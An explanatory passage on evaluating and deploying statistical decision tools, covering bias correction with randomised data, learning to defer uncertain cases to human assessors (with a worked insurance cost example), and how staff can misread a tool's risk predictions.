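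A small randomised sample can be used to correct estimates from a larger set of ordinary records. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) compares ways to do this when evaluating language models, using logs in which the models were not assigned at random. Estimates from the logs alone are steady but biased. One method uses a smaller randomised dataset to learn a simple correction to them. Another blends the two sources and chooses their weights by testing on held-out randomised data. If a school's old records gave a risk of 12 percent for some pupils and its lottery data gave 18 percent, the correction would add about 6 percentage points for similar pupils. It would not fix a flawed exam, because the lottery data rely on the same exam.

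### Passing uncertain cases to people

A tool can also decide the cases it is good at and leave the rest to staff, an approach called learning to defer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends this approach to cases where a person could first buy more information. The best choice is the person, with or without that information, who has the lowest expected cost. Suppose a wrong decision on an insurance claim costs $1,000, a medical report costs $30, and a junior assessor costs $20 an hour and a senior one $50.

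| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 12% | $120 |
| Junior assessor | 15% | $170 |
| Junior assessor with report | 5% | $100 |
| Senior assessor | 8% | $130 |
| Senior assessor with report | 6% | $140 |

The tool should decide unless the report is available. In that case the junior assessor should decide, because the report helps her much more than it helps her senior colleague.

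These error rates depend on the target the insurer measures them against. If it counted a decision as wrong whenever it differed from the senior assessor's, she would never be counted as wrong, and every claim would go to her at $50. If it used a narrow outcome, the tool would defer to people only where they predict that outcome well. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested an earlier deferral method on the Allegheny calls. It did about as well as their combined model at finding removals, but clearly worse at finding confirmed allegations and families offered services.

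Deferral gives staff the cases where the tool's confidence is low or where staff are known to do better, but it doesn't expose the tool's high-confidence mistakes. A tool trained on human decisions will have the highest confidence where people were most consistent, including where they were consistently wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest reversing the usual rule, so that the tool gives no advice where experts nearly always agree and advises on the rest. This saves less staff time, but it prevents staff from mistaking a prediction learned from their own decisions for independent support.

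A system can learn how far to trust an expert. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and Bishop (2025) study a learner that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and can learn from its own results or from an expert's. They prove that an expert's results help to the extent that those results reveal which option is best, and they propose ways to detect an expert who is ineffective or compromised. The proof for data collected in advance assumes that the expert already chooses optimally, but an agency usually doesn't know whether its staff do.

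Staff who receive the remaining cases also need to know what the tool's numbers mean. *2-Step Agent* (2026) simulates a decision maker who updates beliefs about a treatment after seeing a tool's predictions. When the decision maker started with some wrong beliefs, the simulated patients did worse than they did without the tool. In the tutoring scheme, for example, the tool could give a pupil with very low marks an 18 percent risk of failure only because most such pupils had a tutor. A teacher who takes that figure as the risk without a tutor may give the place to someone else.
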